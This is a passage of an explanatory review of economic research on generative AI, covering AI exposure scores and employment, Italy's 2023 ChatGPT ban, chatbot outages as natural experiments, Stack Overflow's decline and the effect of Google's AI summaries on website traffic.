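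The layoffs example makes job losses easier to detect because everybody in it loses their job at once and remains unemployed. A slow loss is much harder to detect because some people leave unemployment while others are still losing their jobs. Meng and Chen use an exit rate of 45 percent a month, which includes people who stop looking for work. Suppose 9 percent of exposed workers lose their jobs to AI, spread evenly over 39 months. About 0.23 percent lose their jobs each month, and at the end of any month the number still unemployed is about 0.23 / 0.45, or roughly 0.5 percent of the group. So AI could eliminate the jobs of almost 9 percent of exposed workers before the gap reached the half-point threshold. If people left unemployment only by finding work, at 24 percent a month, a loss of about 5 percent would be enough to reach it.

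Anthropic's comparison, like any comparison between groups, would also miss harm that affects all groups equally. Massenkoff and McCrory say they would not attribute an equal rise in unemployment across groups to AI, because many tasks are still unaffected by AI.

### Scores built from what people do with chatbots

To tell whether AI contributed to an employment gap, researchers need to know how much AI each occupation uses. Massenkoff and McCrory built a score for this, called observed exposure. They start from ratings by Eloundou's team of which tasks a language model could greatly speed up. Such a task counts as covered only if it also appears often enough in work-related conversations with Claude. It gets full weight if people hand it over to the AI and half weight if they use the AI as a helper. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

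A hypothetical clerk spends half the day on tasks that Claude's users fully automate, a fifth on tasks where they use it as a helper, and the rest on tasks that rarely appear in the conversations. The clerk's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60 percent. In the real data, computer programmers score highest at 75 percent, and data entry keyers reach 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. People use AI for far less than it could do. Language models could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude's use covers 33 percent.

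The score has an advantage over ratings of capability alone because it correlates with the government's forecasts of occupational growth to 2034, and they do not. For every 10 points of extra coverage, an occupation's forecast growth is 0.6 points lower. The score's weakness is that it is based on Claude's customers.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested how much the source of AI usage data affects estimates of the relationship between AI exposure and employment. Computing and mathematical workers are 3.4 percent of American employees, but their kind of work makes up 32 percent of conversations in the consumer version of Claude and 52 percent of its use through the business interface, where companies connect their own software to it. Food preparation workers are 8.8 percent of employees, but their kind of work makes up 0.7 percent of conversations. Yin and Ogut rebuilt the Anthropic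 exposure score ten times, changing only the source of the usage data, and ran the same regression of employment on exposure with each version, using American Community Survey data for 2015 to 2024.

The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9 depending on which release of Claude's consumer data was used, even though the employment data covered the same people and jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with 0.12 percentage points less employment in the first release and 0.22 points less in the latest. Replacing consumer use of Claude with business use reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that had both.

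Yin and Ogut attribute this to the mix of users, and correct for it by dividing each occupation's score by its over-representation on the platform. An occupation whose share of conversations is nine times its share of workers has its score divided by nine. This correction reduces the estimated link with employment by 93 percent for the Anthropic score, to about zero, and by 42 percent for a score based on Microsoft Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely.

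The correction may remove too much. Programmers are over-represented partly because Claude is popular with software companies, but also because it is useful for programming, and a researcher studying how actual use affects jobs would want to keep that second part. Business customers also use Claude for different tasks, so differences in who the users are may not be the only reason the sign reverses. Still, an estimate from one company's usage data might be half as large or have the opposite sign if it were made with another company's data.

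### How many lost jobs a null result allows

Studies that find no significant effect are easy to read as evidence that AI has cost no jobs. Meng and Chen calculated how many lost jobs such findings actually rule out. They used Anthropic's observed exposure and their own CPS version of the Yale comparison, and proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, according to a regular survey of workers.
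2. The same workers reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours. Over the dates that match the Yale comparison, the ratio of time saved to time spent with AI was 0.36, so an hour with AI saves about 22 minutes.
3. Meng and Chen assume that AI hours are proportional to the exposure score. On their figures, an occupation's share of hours with AI is 0.46 times its score, or 23 percent for a score of 0.5.
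4. Their results imply that the exposed occupations score about 0.28 higher than the others on average. They would therefore spend 0.46 × 0.28 ≈ 0.129, or about 13 percentage points, more of their time with AI.
5. If employers turned every saved minute into fewer jobs, employment in exposed occupations would be 0.36 × 0.129 ≈ 4.6 percent lower relative to the others. Meng and Chen call this full conversion.

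The interval in their CPS comparison goes down to a loss of 5.0 percent. Dividing this by the extra time with AI gives 0.050 / 0.129 ≈ 0.39. The survey therefore allows employment losses of up to 0.39 for each unit of working time spent with AI, and full conversion needs only 0.36. (Meng and Chen do the calculation in logarithms and occupation by occupation, but this shorter version gives the same result.)

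AI could already have eliminated as many jobs as its time savings would permit, around 2 percent of all jobs, without causing a visible decline. It could also have created some jobs, since the estimate is a small gain for exposed occupations. A version based on Chandar's comparison of occupations gives an even looser limit, 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is small. One variant, which removes the 2015 to 2019 trend, appeared to exclude full conversion in an earlier run that simulated the uncertainty with 499 random draws. With nearly two million draws, the limit for this variant was 0.38, which does not exclude full conversion.

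The calculation is valid only if jobs respond to AI in the same way in every occupation and the usual conditions of parallel trends and no spillovers hold. The workers who reported their AI use must also resemble those in the CPS, and their reports of time saved must be roughly right. These workers' hours don't include time that AI spends working without a person present. Meng and Chen disclose that they chose their methods after seeing the main results.

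The assumption in step 3 looks the weakest. When Meng and Chen compared 22 broad groups of occupations, AI hours rose with exposure only about 0.23 times as steeply as the proportional rule requires, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.56. If that held for individual occupations, full conversion would open a gap of only about 1 percent between exposed and other jobs, which is too small for the CPS comparison to detect. Meng and Chen note that group averages cannot establish the relationship for individual occupations, but an error of this kind in the assumption would weaken the null result.

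Government estimates of employment by occupation, which come from employers instead of households, are inconclusive. Across 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025, employment growth was slightly lower in occupations more exposed to AI, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The standard error would have to shrink by half to two thirds before this regression could rule out full conversion.

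The Danish records put a tighter limit on possible job losses. Meng and Chen compared the largest loss of young workers' jobs that Humlum and Vestergaard's interval allows with the time that Danish chatbot users say they save. That loss equals 34 to 36 percent of the saved time, or up to 43 percent under a different assumption about how much employer encouragement raises chatbot use. It would be 100 percent if all the saved time had turned into job losses. The comparison assumes that only young workers lost jobs, and that people who took up chatbots because their employer encouraged them save as much time as other users.

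## Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chats and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, to stop processing Italians' data. In a later decision, the authority said it had objected to how OpenAI had used personal data to train the model, to false information in ChatGPT's answers, and to the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13 (Garante Privacy, 2024). OpenAI responded to the order by blocking Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. From 31 March to 28 April, people in Italy could open ChatGPT only by disguising their location. The block ended after OpenAI added age checks and a way for people to object to training on their data.

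Italians lost access to ChatGPT because a regulator banned it, whereas employers in Denmark and the United States chose whether to adopt AI, which made adopters hard to compare with other firms. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the regulator was enforcing privacy law, not responding to ChatGPT's effects on the economy. They found no press article warning of the ban, so people had no reason to adjust beforehand. France, Spain and Portugal kept their access and share a central bank with Italy, so a change in interest rates should affect both sides of the comparison.

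The ban still provides weaker evidence than a lottery for access would, because it applied to only one country. Anything else that happened only in Italy that month, such as a public holiday, can look like an effect of the ban, even in data on tens of thousands of people.

### Three answers from Italian programmers

GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, records the date of every public contribution. Researchers have used these records in three difference-in-differences comparisons of Italians with their neighbours.

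| Study | Comparison countries | Period | All Italians studied | Newer users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Days around the ban | Software releases down about 50% for two business days, among those listing an organisation | No significant change |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No significant change in output | Output up by about 10% at first |
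| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

The 50 percent in the first row comes from very few events. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) covers roughly 960 Italians who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On a normal day, about 2.4 percent of such users released software, so the estimate amounts to about a dozen fewer Italians releasing something on each of two days. Its 95 percent interval runs from a drop of about a tenth to one of about nine tenths. These programmers' total activity did not change detectably.

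The same two economists replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 users. They found that programmers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became more productive without ChatGPT, and that project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The economists suggest that beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's wrong answers, though they could not rule out that it had distracted them. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests).

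*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for beginners. The study followed 88,022 users and counted the projects, code changes and proposed changes each made per week. Output fell by 15.2 percent among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and did not change significantly among the rest.

The two later studies differ in how they define a beginner, which countries they use for comparison, and how they measure output. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a programmer was active on a given day, but they found similar results when they counted contributions instead. None of these differences obviously turns a gain for beginners into a loss. A sudden ban removes the problem of who chooses to use AI, but researchers must still choose an outcome, period and comparison group, and here those choices were enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

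The longer study has more data, but its estimate depends heavily on February. Relative to the comparison countries, Italian output was 6 to 7 percent higher in the first two weeks of the data than in the last week before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues note that neither difference is statistically significant. But with standard errors of about 4.6 points, the check could reliably detect a gap in any one week only if it was about 13 percent or more. Averaging their weekly figures puts output during the ban 6.4 percent below the previous eight weeks, as they report, but only about 4 percent below the previous four.

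The recovery is better evidence that the ban had an effect. Output went back to its March level after 28 April, and there would be no reason for a decline that began in February to stop when ChatGPT returned. Even so, the weekly pattern is odd. Compared with the last week before the ban, output was down by 8, 3, 1 and then 7 percent in successive weeks. People finding ways round the block could explain why the drop faded, but not why it came back. The fourth week included Italy's Liberation Day holiday, on Tuesday 25 April. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but that would not account for people who also took the Monday off. Portugal has a holiday on the same date, but most of the comparison programmers are French.

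Bonabi and colleagues also report that access to ChatGPT raised "knowledge sharing", meaning code reviews, bug reports and discussions, by 9.6 percent. The figure comes from comparing the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so access alone cannot explain the difference. Sharing did not change significantly during the ban.

### Share prices and analysts

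Bertomeu and colleagues studied the ban's effect on listed companies. They matched 228 Italian firms with 228 firms elsewhere in the European Union and Britain in the same industry with similar size and profits. They classed firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to ChatGPT. Over the four weeks of the ban, the exposed Italian firms lost about 9 percent of their value relative to the comparison firms. The Italian market as a whole did not move detectably.

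Only part of the 9 percent comes from exposed Italian firms doing poorly. They trailed other Italian firms by about 4 points, while exposed firms in the other countries beat less exposed firms there by 4.7 points during the same weeks. The estimate therefore assumes that exposed Italian firms would have made a similar gain relative to less exposed firms if ChatGPT had stayed available.

The 9 percent is also too large to come only from losing ChatGPT for four weeks. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks (1/13 of a year) would lower its value by 1 / (13 × 15), or about 0.5 percent. Investors must have been reacting to something longer-lasting, if they were reacting to the ban at all. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable reversal in the two months after ChatGPT came back, and suggest that investors had become less confident about how regulators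 would treat AI in Italy. If so, the 9 percent is mostly an estimate of the effect of worries about regulation.

Their comparison of financial analysts is more convincing because it holds the company constant. They used the country codes of office phone numbers to identify analysts in Italy, then compared them with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian firms. News about a company should reach both groups, but only the analysts in Italy had lost ChatGPT. During the ban, the analysts in Italy were 10.9 percent less likely to issue an earnings forecast.

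The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), concentrates on these analysts. Using software that detects AI-written text, it shows that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. The effects were also stronger among those whose earlier reports had looked more like AI's work. This is the most direct evidence from any of these studies that the ban reduced people's use of AI, and that this reduction changed their output.

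Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with those of hotels in Germany and France. They conclude that access to ChatGPT increases the number of reviews people write on desktop computers. But many guests at Italian hotels live abroad and could have written their reviews at home with ChatGPT, so a hotel's location only roughly indicates which reviewers lost access.

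### Who really lost access

Comparing all Italian programmers with all French ones understates the ban's effect on those who lost access to ChatGPT. The measured effect is an average that also includes Italians who had never used ChatGPT and Italians who got round the ban, for instance with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country.

Italians immediately looked for ways around the block. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban, by about half of the search index's maximum. Use of Tor bridges, which also hide a user's location, rose by about 9 percent that week. Neither figure shows how many programmers regained access to ChatGPT, and many companies forbid such workarounds on their networks.

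If researchers knew the share of people who lost access, they could correct for this. Suppose 500 of 1,000 Italian programmers used ChatGPT before the ban, and 200 of those got round it. The other 300, or 30 percent of the total, lost access. If the output of all 1,000 fell by 3 percent relative to their French counterparts, then

effect on those who lost access = effect on everyone / share who lost access = 3% / 0.30 = 10%.

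The correction assumes that the ban affected output only by taking ChatGPT away, so that people who never used it and people who got round the ban worked exactly as before. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper gives a reason to doubt this, since it attributes the two-day drop in releases mainly to time spent finding a workaround. If the 200 who got round the ban lost 2 percent of their output to slow connections and fiddling with settings, they would account for 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 points of the 3 percent fall. The effect on those who lost access would then be 2.6 / 0.30, or about 8.7 percent. The correction also assumes that publicity about the ban did not lead anyone to take up ChatGPT.

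The result also depends heavily on the share of programmers who lost access. If only 10 percent had, the same 3 percent fall would imply a 30 percent loss for each of them. Dividing by the share enlarges the standard error along with the estimate, so it doesn't make the result any more certain.

When an employer can see who uses a tool, correcting for non-use is routine. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which some customer service agents received an AI assistant, but not all of them used it. Dividing by the rate of actual use showed that, for agents who used the assistant, the share of dissatisfied customers fell by 5.4 percentage points, from about 35 percent. Nobody has a comparable record of use for Italian programmers in April 2023.

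The formula can still serve as a rough check if we work backwards from the fall in output to the share of programmers who lost access. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot completed about 26 percent more tasks. Losing such a tool would cut output by 1 − 1/1.26, or about 21 percent. If losing ChatGPT had the same effect, a 6.4 percent fall overall would mean that about 31 percent of Italian programmers lost access, which is believable. The 15.2 percent fall among beginners would mean that about 74 percent of them lost access, which is harder to believe because ChatGPT had been out for only four months and workarounds were freely available. Either beginners depended on ChatGPT much more than Copilot's users did on Copilot, or 15.2 percent is too high.

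The corrected figure would describe only the people who lost access. They may have been the people who needed ChatGPT least, since those who needed it most had the strongest reason to set up a VPN.

### Outages and closed countries

Researchers have also treated chatbot outages as a series of very short bans. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just been in the news. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (WashU Olin, 2025) describes a similar result, in which small investors' trades during outages stopped following an AI-derived measure of sentiment.

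ChatGPT outages have an advantage over the Italian ban because they recur, and the same unrelated event is unlikely to coincide with every one. But suitable outages are scarce. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found 21 full outages that overlapped with American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. Servers may also fail because unusually many people are using them, in which case outage hours differ from ordinary hours in more than ChatGPT's availability.

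*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) uses outages as an instrumental variable, counting how many minutes ChatGPT was down while each student worked on each question. Outages change how much students can use the chatbot for reasons unrelated to their ability, so the researchers can estimate how copying ChatGPT's solutions affects later grades. They apply the same correction as above, scaling by how much the outages reduced use.

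The most recent work, *AIDA* (2026), compiles a registry of 709 disruptions at 17 AI vendors and uses it to study automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. While OpenAI's services were down, developers launched new trading programs at 0.68 times the normal rate (interval 0.48 to 0.94). Programs already running traded at 0.99 times their normal rate. So the developers seem to have relied on AI to write the programs but not to run them.

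In the period after an outage, measured over the same length of time as the outage itself, launches occurred at about twice the normal rate, though this estimate is imprecise. Much of the missing work had apparently only been postponed. A study that ended when the service came back would have counted that work as lost.

Permanent blocks may not keep people out, which limits their use for studying longer periods. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, among other countries. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for words characteristic of ChatGPT, such as "delve", in scientific preprints up to August 2023 and found that use of the chatbot was 7.7 percent higher in countries without official access. A study that treated researchers in those countries as non-users would have put many ChatGPT users in its comparison group.

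Comparing places that received a tool at different times avoids some of these problems. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. According to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), the tool changed the petitions people wrote but did not make them more successful. The researchers could not reliably tell who had used the tool, so they estimated the effect of having access to it. Australians could also have used ChatGPT before they got the tool.

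### From four weeks to several years

Italy was briefly close to being a country without AI, so comparing it with France could show effects that comparisons between firms miss. If every Italian company loses ChatGPT, none gains an advantage over its Italian rivals, and the comparison with France includes any resulting changes in Italian prices and wages. But four weeks is too short for prices and wages to adjust. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's American data, the fall in junior jobs built up over about two years. An Italian firm in April 2023 had little reason to rehire anyone, because most people expected ChatGPT to return soon.

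Taking a tool away also differs from never having had it. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that beginners may have relied on ChatGPT too much. If they had skipped learning things they could get from the chatbot, their output during the ban would have been lower than if ChatGPT had never existed, and the measured loss would overstate what the tool had added. For experienced staff, the loss could understate it, since they still remembered how they had worked five months earlier.

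The estimates also describe a version of ChatGPT that no longer exists. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained errors. Their explanation for the beginners' gain depends on such errors, so it would not apply to models that make far fewer. A regulator also could not easily repeat the experiment by blocking one company, because users could now switch to another chatbot within minutes. Most Italians who lost ChatGPT had no close substitute, since Google's chatbot reached the European Union only in July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude in May 2024.

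## Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and news sites after AI answers arrived

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In March 2014, its busiest month, users asked 207,204 questions. In July 2026 they asked 1,442, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, which reported counts from Stack Overflow's public database.

| Year | New questions | Average change per year since the row above |
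|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 | −7% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | +6% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

The database omits deleted questions, and moderators and users have had longer to delete old questions than new ones. The early counts are therefore too low, and the true fall is probably even steeper. Counts from unfinished months, however, can exaggerate the fall. In early January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* put the monthly volume at about 300, but the count for the whole of January was 2,910.

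### Comparing Stack Overflow with sites that AI had barely touched

The steepest falls came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much of the early fall ChatGPT caused. It uses a difference-in-differences analysis of weekly posts (questions and answers together) from January 2022 to May 2023, comparing Stack Overflow with four smaller sites. Two of them, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, serve programmers in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics and Math Overflow, take questions about university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT answered badly at the time.

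In the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had on average 15 percent fewer posts than expected from the comparison sites. The gap began to widen about eight weeks after the release and reached about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. The average gap for questions alone was 10 percent, which is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The three researchers call 25 percent a lower bound, because some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT anyway and may have posted less as a result. That holds only if Stack Overflow and the comparison sites would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT. As with the Italian ban, anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow would be counted as an effect of ChatGPT. The comparison sites also had problems, since Russia invaded Ukraine early in the period, but the result holds without the Russian and Chinese sites.

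Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, measured visits to Stack Overflow as well as posts. They compared the site's daily visits with a synthetic control built from other popular websites. After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow fell about a million visitors a day, or 12 percent, below the control. Their traffic data began in September 2022, so they had only three months before the release to check that the control tracked the site.

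One study compared the trend in questions on each of Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics over the winter of 2022–23 with the trend over the previous winter. Questions fell markedly. The same comparison showed no decline in Reddit communities devoted to the same programming topics. The study suggests that Reddit's programmers have closer social ties, which a chatbot cannot replace. Some people leaving Stack Overflow may also have taken their questions to Reddit, which would hide a loss there.

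Both teams found that posts fell unevenly across topics, which is some of the better evidence that AI was responsible. Posts fell more for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, which gave ChatGPT more public code to learn from. They fell less for topics such as Amazon's cloud services, where the answer often depends on how one company has set up its systems. A general loss of interest in the site would not obviously produce that pattern. But popular languages also have the most old answers on the site, so their users may have had less need to post new questions.

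The two teams disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions became steadily older, so newcomers seemed to be leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the other sites, posts by first-time users fell by only about 8 percent, while posts by people who had posted up to a hundred times before fell by more than 20 percent. Some of the difference may arise because Burtch's team measured account age and Del Rio-Chanona's counted earlier posts.

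### An older decline, the pandemic and the moderators

Stack Overflow's decline began long before ChatGPT, around 2014 according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. Weekly posts fell from roughly 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or about 7,000 to 8,000 a year, then dropped by another 20,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe that six-month drop as more than five years' worth of the earlier decline, though by their own figures it is closer to three.

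*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023), the first version of the study, gave each site its own linear trend in a regression on data going back to 2019. The estimate was 15.6 percent, almost the same as in the later version without the trends. So a steady decline that continued at its old pace does not explain the result.

The pandemic makes the trend harder to interpret. Questions jumped in 2020 and then fell by about 15 percent a year. The yearly counts suggest that this adjustment was over by 2022, though it would have been reasonable then to expect further falls as programmers returned to offices and old habits. If questions had kept falling by 7 percent a year from 2019, as they had before the pandemic, users would have asked about 1.41 million in 2022, but they asked 1.34 million. The pandemic's extra questions had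 already disappeared, so losing them cannot account for the 41 percent fall in 2023 or the larger ones that followed.

Even a pessimistic forecast made in 2022 that assumed the steeper decline of 15 percent a year would have predicted about 820,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the number users asked.

Moderation is another possible explanation for the drop in Stack Overflow questions. Newcomers had complained for years that the site's volunteers closed their questions or marked them down without explanation. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which were closed, got no response or received an unexplained negative score. Despite these long-standing complaints, users asked more than 1.3 million questions in 2022. Moderators went on strike in the summer of 2023 over the site's policy on AI-generated content, but this was too late to affect the estimates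 above.

But hostile moderation may have made ChatGPT's effect on the site larger. If programmers put up with being snubbed only because they had nowhere else to ask, ChatGPT gave them an alternative, and a friendlier site might have kept more of them. The loss would then count towards both causes, like the five jobs in the invented company that neither AI nor high interest rates would have eliminated alone.

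### Sixty-six launches that never happened

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 Reddit communities where people ask for facts and procedures, such as legal or technical advice, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting, where members mostly share projects and photos. From one winter and spring to the next, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones. The interval around this estimate excludes declines larger than 3.4 percent.

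They then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, treating each as ChatGPT's release date. A sound comparison should have found no effect at those dates. Instead, they found that different types of community had been diverging all along, at rates comparable to the effects other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. In communities for idle curiosity, such as those for identifying half-remembered films, posts fell 18.3 percent after the real release (p = 0.002). But these communities had already been shrinking by about 18 percent a year relative to the hobby communities.

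Steady post counts could hide a drop in human posting if AI-written posts had made up the difference. To check, Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through software that scores how predictable the wording is to a language model. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, less than the 5.1 points needed to hide even the smallest decline reported for Reddit.

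They argue that drift alone could have produced the published estimates for Stack Overflow too, since none of those studies used a comparison group from the same platform and months that AI could not easily replace. This criticism is a little too strong for Burtch and colleagues' design, because a steady decline appears in both winters and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But a decline that was speeding up for other reasons would not cancel out, and Stack Overflow's had been speeding up since 2020.

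The estimates for the first six months are also shaky. Ibrahim and Zaki list a study by Xue and co-authors that put the fall in Stack Overflow's activity at 2.6 percent in its conference version and 14 percent in a later version. This literature gives no firm answer on whether ChatGPT had reduced the site's posts by 10 or 25 percent by mid-2023.

Stack Overflow's later loss of 99 percent of its questions is far larger than the ordinary drift between communities, which tends to be a few percent a year. But the original comparison can't be used to measure AI's share of that fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend it beyond May 2023 because good models had become available in Russia and China and had also learnt to do mathematics. The comparison sites therefore stopped being usable at about the time the effect became easiest to see.

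In 2026 Stack Overflow is mostly an archive, with roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Users asked 12,322 questions in the first seven months of the year. July's count was a third higher than June's, but one month's rise is too little to show that the decline has stopped. These numbers don't measure how many people still read the old answers.

### Wikipedia in English, German and French

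In May 2024, Google started showing all American users AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its search links. The answers draw on other websites and link to a few of them, so they could either send readers to those sites or make a visit unnecessary.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used Wikipedia to study how Google's AI summaries affect visits to websites. About 40 percent of the traffic to English Wikipedia comes from the United States. Readers of the German and French editions live mostly in Europe, where Google did not show the summaries by default until 2025. The researchers matched about half a million English articles with the German articles on the same subjects, and did the same for French. They then counted the readers who arrived from search engines each month from December 2023 to December 2024.

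The average article had this many visits a month from search engines:

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (articles matched with German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English (articles matched with French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

English search traffic fell to 84.3 percent of its earlier level and German traffic to 89.2 percent. The ratio is 0.945, so English traffic was about 5.5 percent lower than if it had followed the German edition. Against the French edition, the figure is 4.8 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that this amounts to about 100 million lost visits a month. About 11 of the 16 percentage points of the raw fall also occurred in editions whose readers mostly had no summaries, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made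 the loss due to Google look three times as large.

The estimate passes some checks, including one in which the economists pretended that the summaries had started in March 2024 and found no significant change. But they also calculated that the result would become inconclusive if, after May 2024, other causes moved English and German readership apart by more than 40 percent of the largest movement between them in the previous five months. For French the limit is 35 percent. Germany hosted the European football championship and Paris the Olympics that summer, which could have raised readership of the German and French editions, while the American presidential election could have raised readership of the English one.

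The result also depends on the comparison chosen. The estimated loss is 16.5 percent when measured against the Japanese edition over a shorter period. The economists treat that figure only as support for the direction of the effect, since Japanese readers differ more from English ones.

A rough calculation suggests that the estimated 5 percent fall is plausible, if somewhat high. If only American readers were affected, and they supply 40 percent of the traffic, an overall fall of 5.1 percent means a fall of about 13 percent among Americans. An experiment described below found that a summary removes about 40 percent of the clicks on searches where it appears. At that rate, Google must have shown summaries on about a third of the American searches that would have led to Wikipedia. Audits by outside firms put the share for all Google searches nearer 18 percent. But Wikipedia answers the kind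 of factual question that tends to attract a summary, and Google had extended the feature to more countries before the end of 2024.

An earlier study by Lyu and co-authors, described by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, compared Wikipedia articles in the same language. After ChatGPT came out, popular new articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write lost more readers than articles that resembled it less. Reddit, however, gained activity from Google's summaries. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, a study by Zhang, Cui and Zhang found that the summaries raised the number of comments in the affected communities by 12 percent and left the number of posts unchanged. The summaries cite Reddit unusually often, and many of the readers they send there would not have found it among the ordinary results.

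### Google chooses which searches get a summary

Most figures in the public argument about lost clicks come from a simpler comparison, between search pages with and without an AI summary. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that Google users are less likely to click on a link when an AI summary appears. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the numbers from panel browsing data. People clicked on a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The paper includes a warning that such data cannot establish cause.

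Google does not show summaries on a random set of searches, which makes their effect on clicks difficult to measure. Someone who types "how many ounces in a cup" may find the answer in the preview text under the first link and never click, whether or not there is a summary. Someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website. Suppose that 8 percent of factual searches end in a click with or without a summary, that 15 percent of all other searches do, and that Google puts summaries only on the factual ones. The data would then show a click rate of 8 percent for searches with summaries and 15 percent for those without, even though the summaries had changed nothing.

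The set of searches that show Google's AI summaries can also change over time. PPC Land reports that the search-marketing firm Ahrefs associated the summaries with 34.5 percent fewer clicks for top-ranked pages in April 2025 and 58 percent fewer in February 2026. People may have come to trust the summaries more in those ten months, or Google may have begun showing them on different searches. Only Google has the full record of which searches showed them.

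In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) hid Google's AI summaries from randomly chosen users. They had 1,065 Americans install a desktop browser extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026. One group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted each summary before it appeared and moved the links up to fill the space. More than 95 percent of both groups either noticed no change or were not sure. The extension also recorded which searches would have had a summary, so the researchers could compare those searches across the two groups.

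Google generated an AI summary for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, while people whose browser extension hid it made 0.61. The summaries therefore reduced these clicks by about 38 percent. Agarwal and Sen put the loss at 39.8 percent in a revised version of their paper. On the other searches, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate, 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search.

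The experiment also shows how far off the simple comparison would have been. Among people who saw Google as usual, 28 percent of searches with a summary led to at least one outside click, against 50 percent of searches without one, a relative gap of 44 percent. When the summaries were hidden, 46 percent of the searches that would have had one led to a click. The summaries therefore reduced the share from 46 to 28 percent, a relative fall of 39 percent, and the other four points of the gap came from the kind of search Google had picked for summaries. The simple comparison exaggerated the effect only slightly in this sample, but nobody could have known that without random assignment, and it may not hold for other users or for 2025.

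Nearly all the loss came from searches with the summary at the very top of the page, where hiding it raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60. Hiding summaries that appeared lower down made no difference. Google does not place the summaries at random, so this does not prove that moving them down would restore the clicks.

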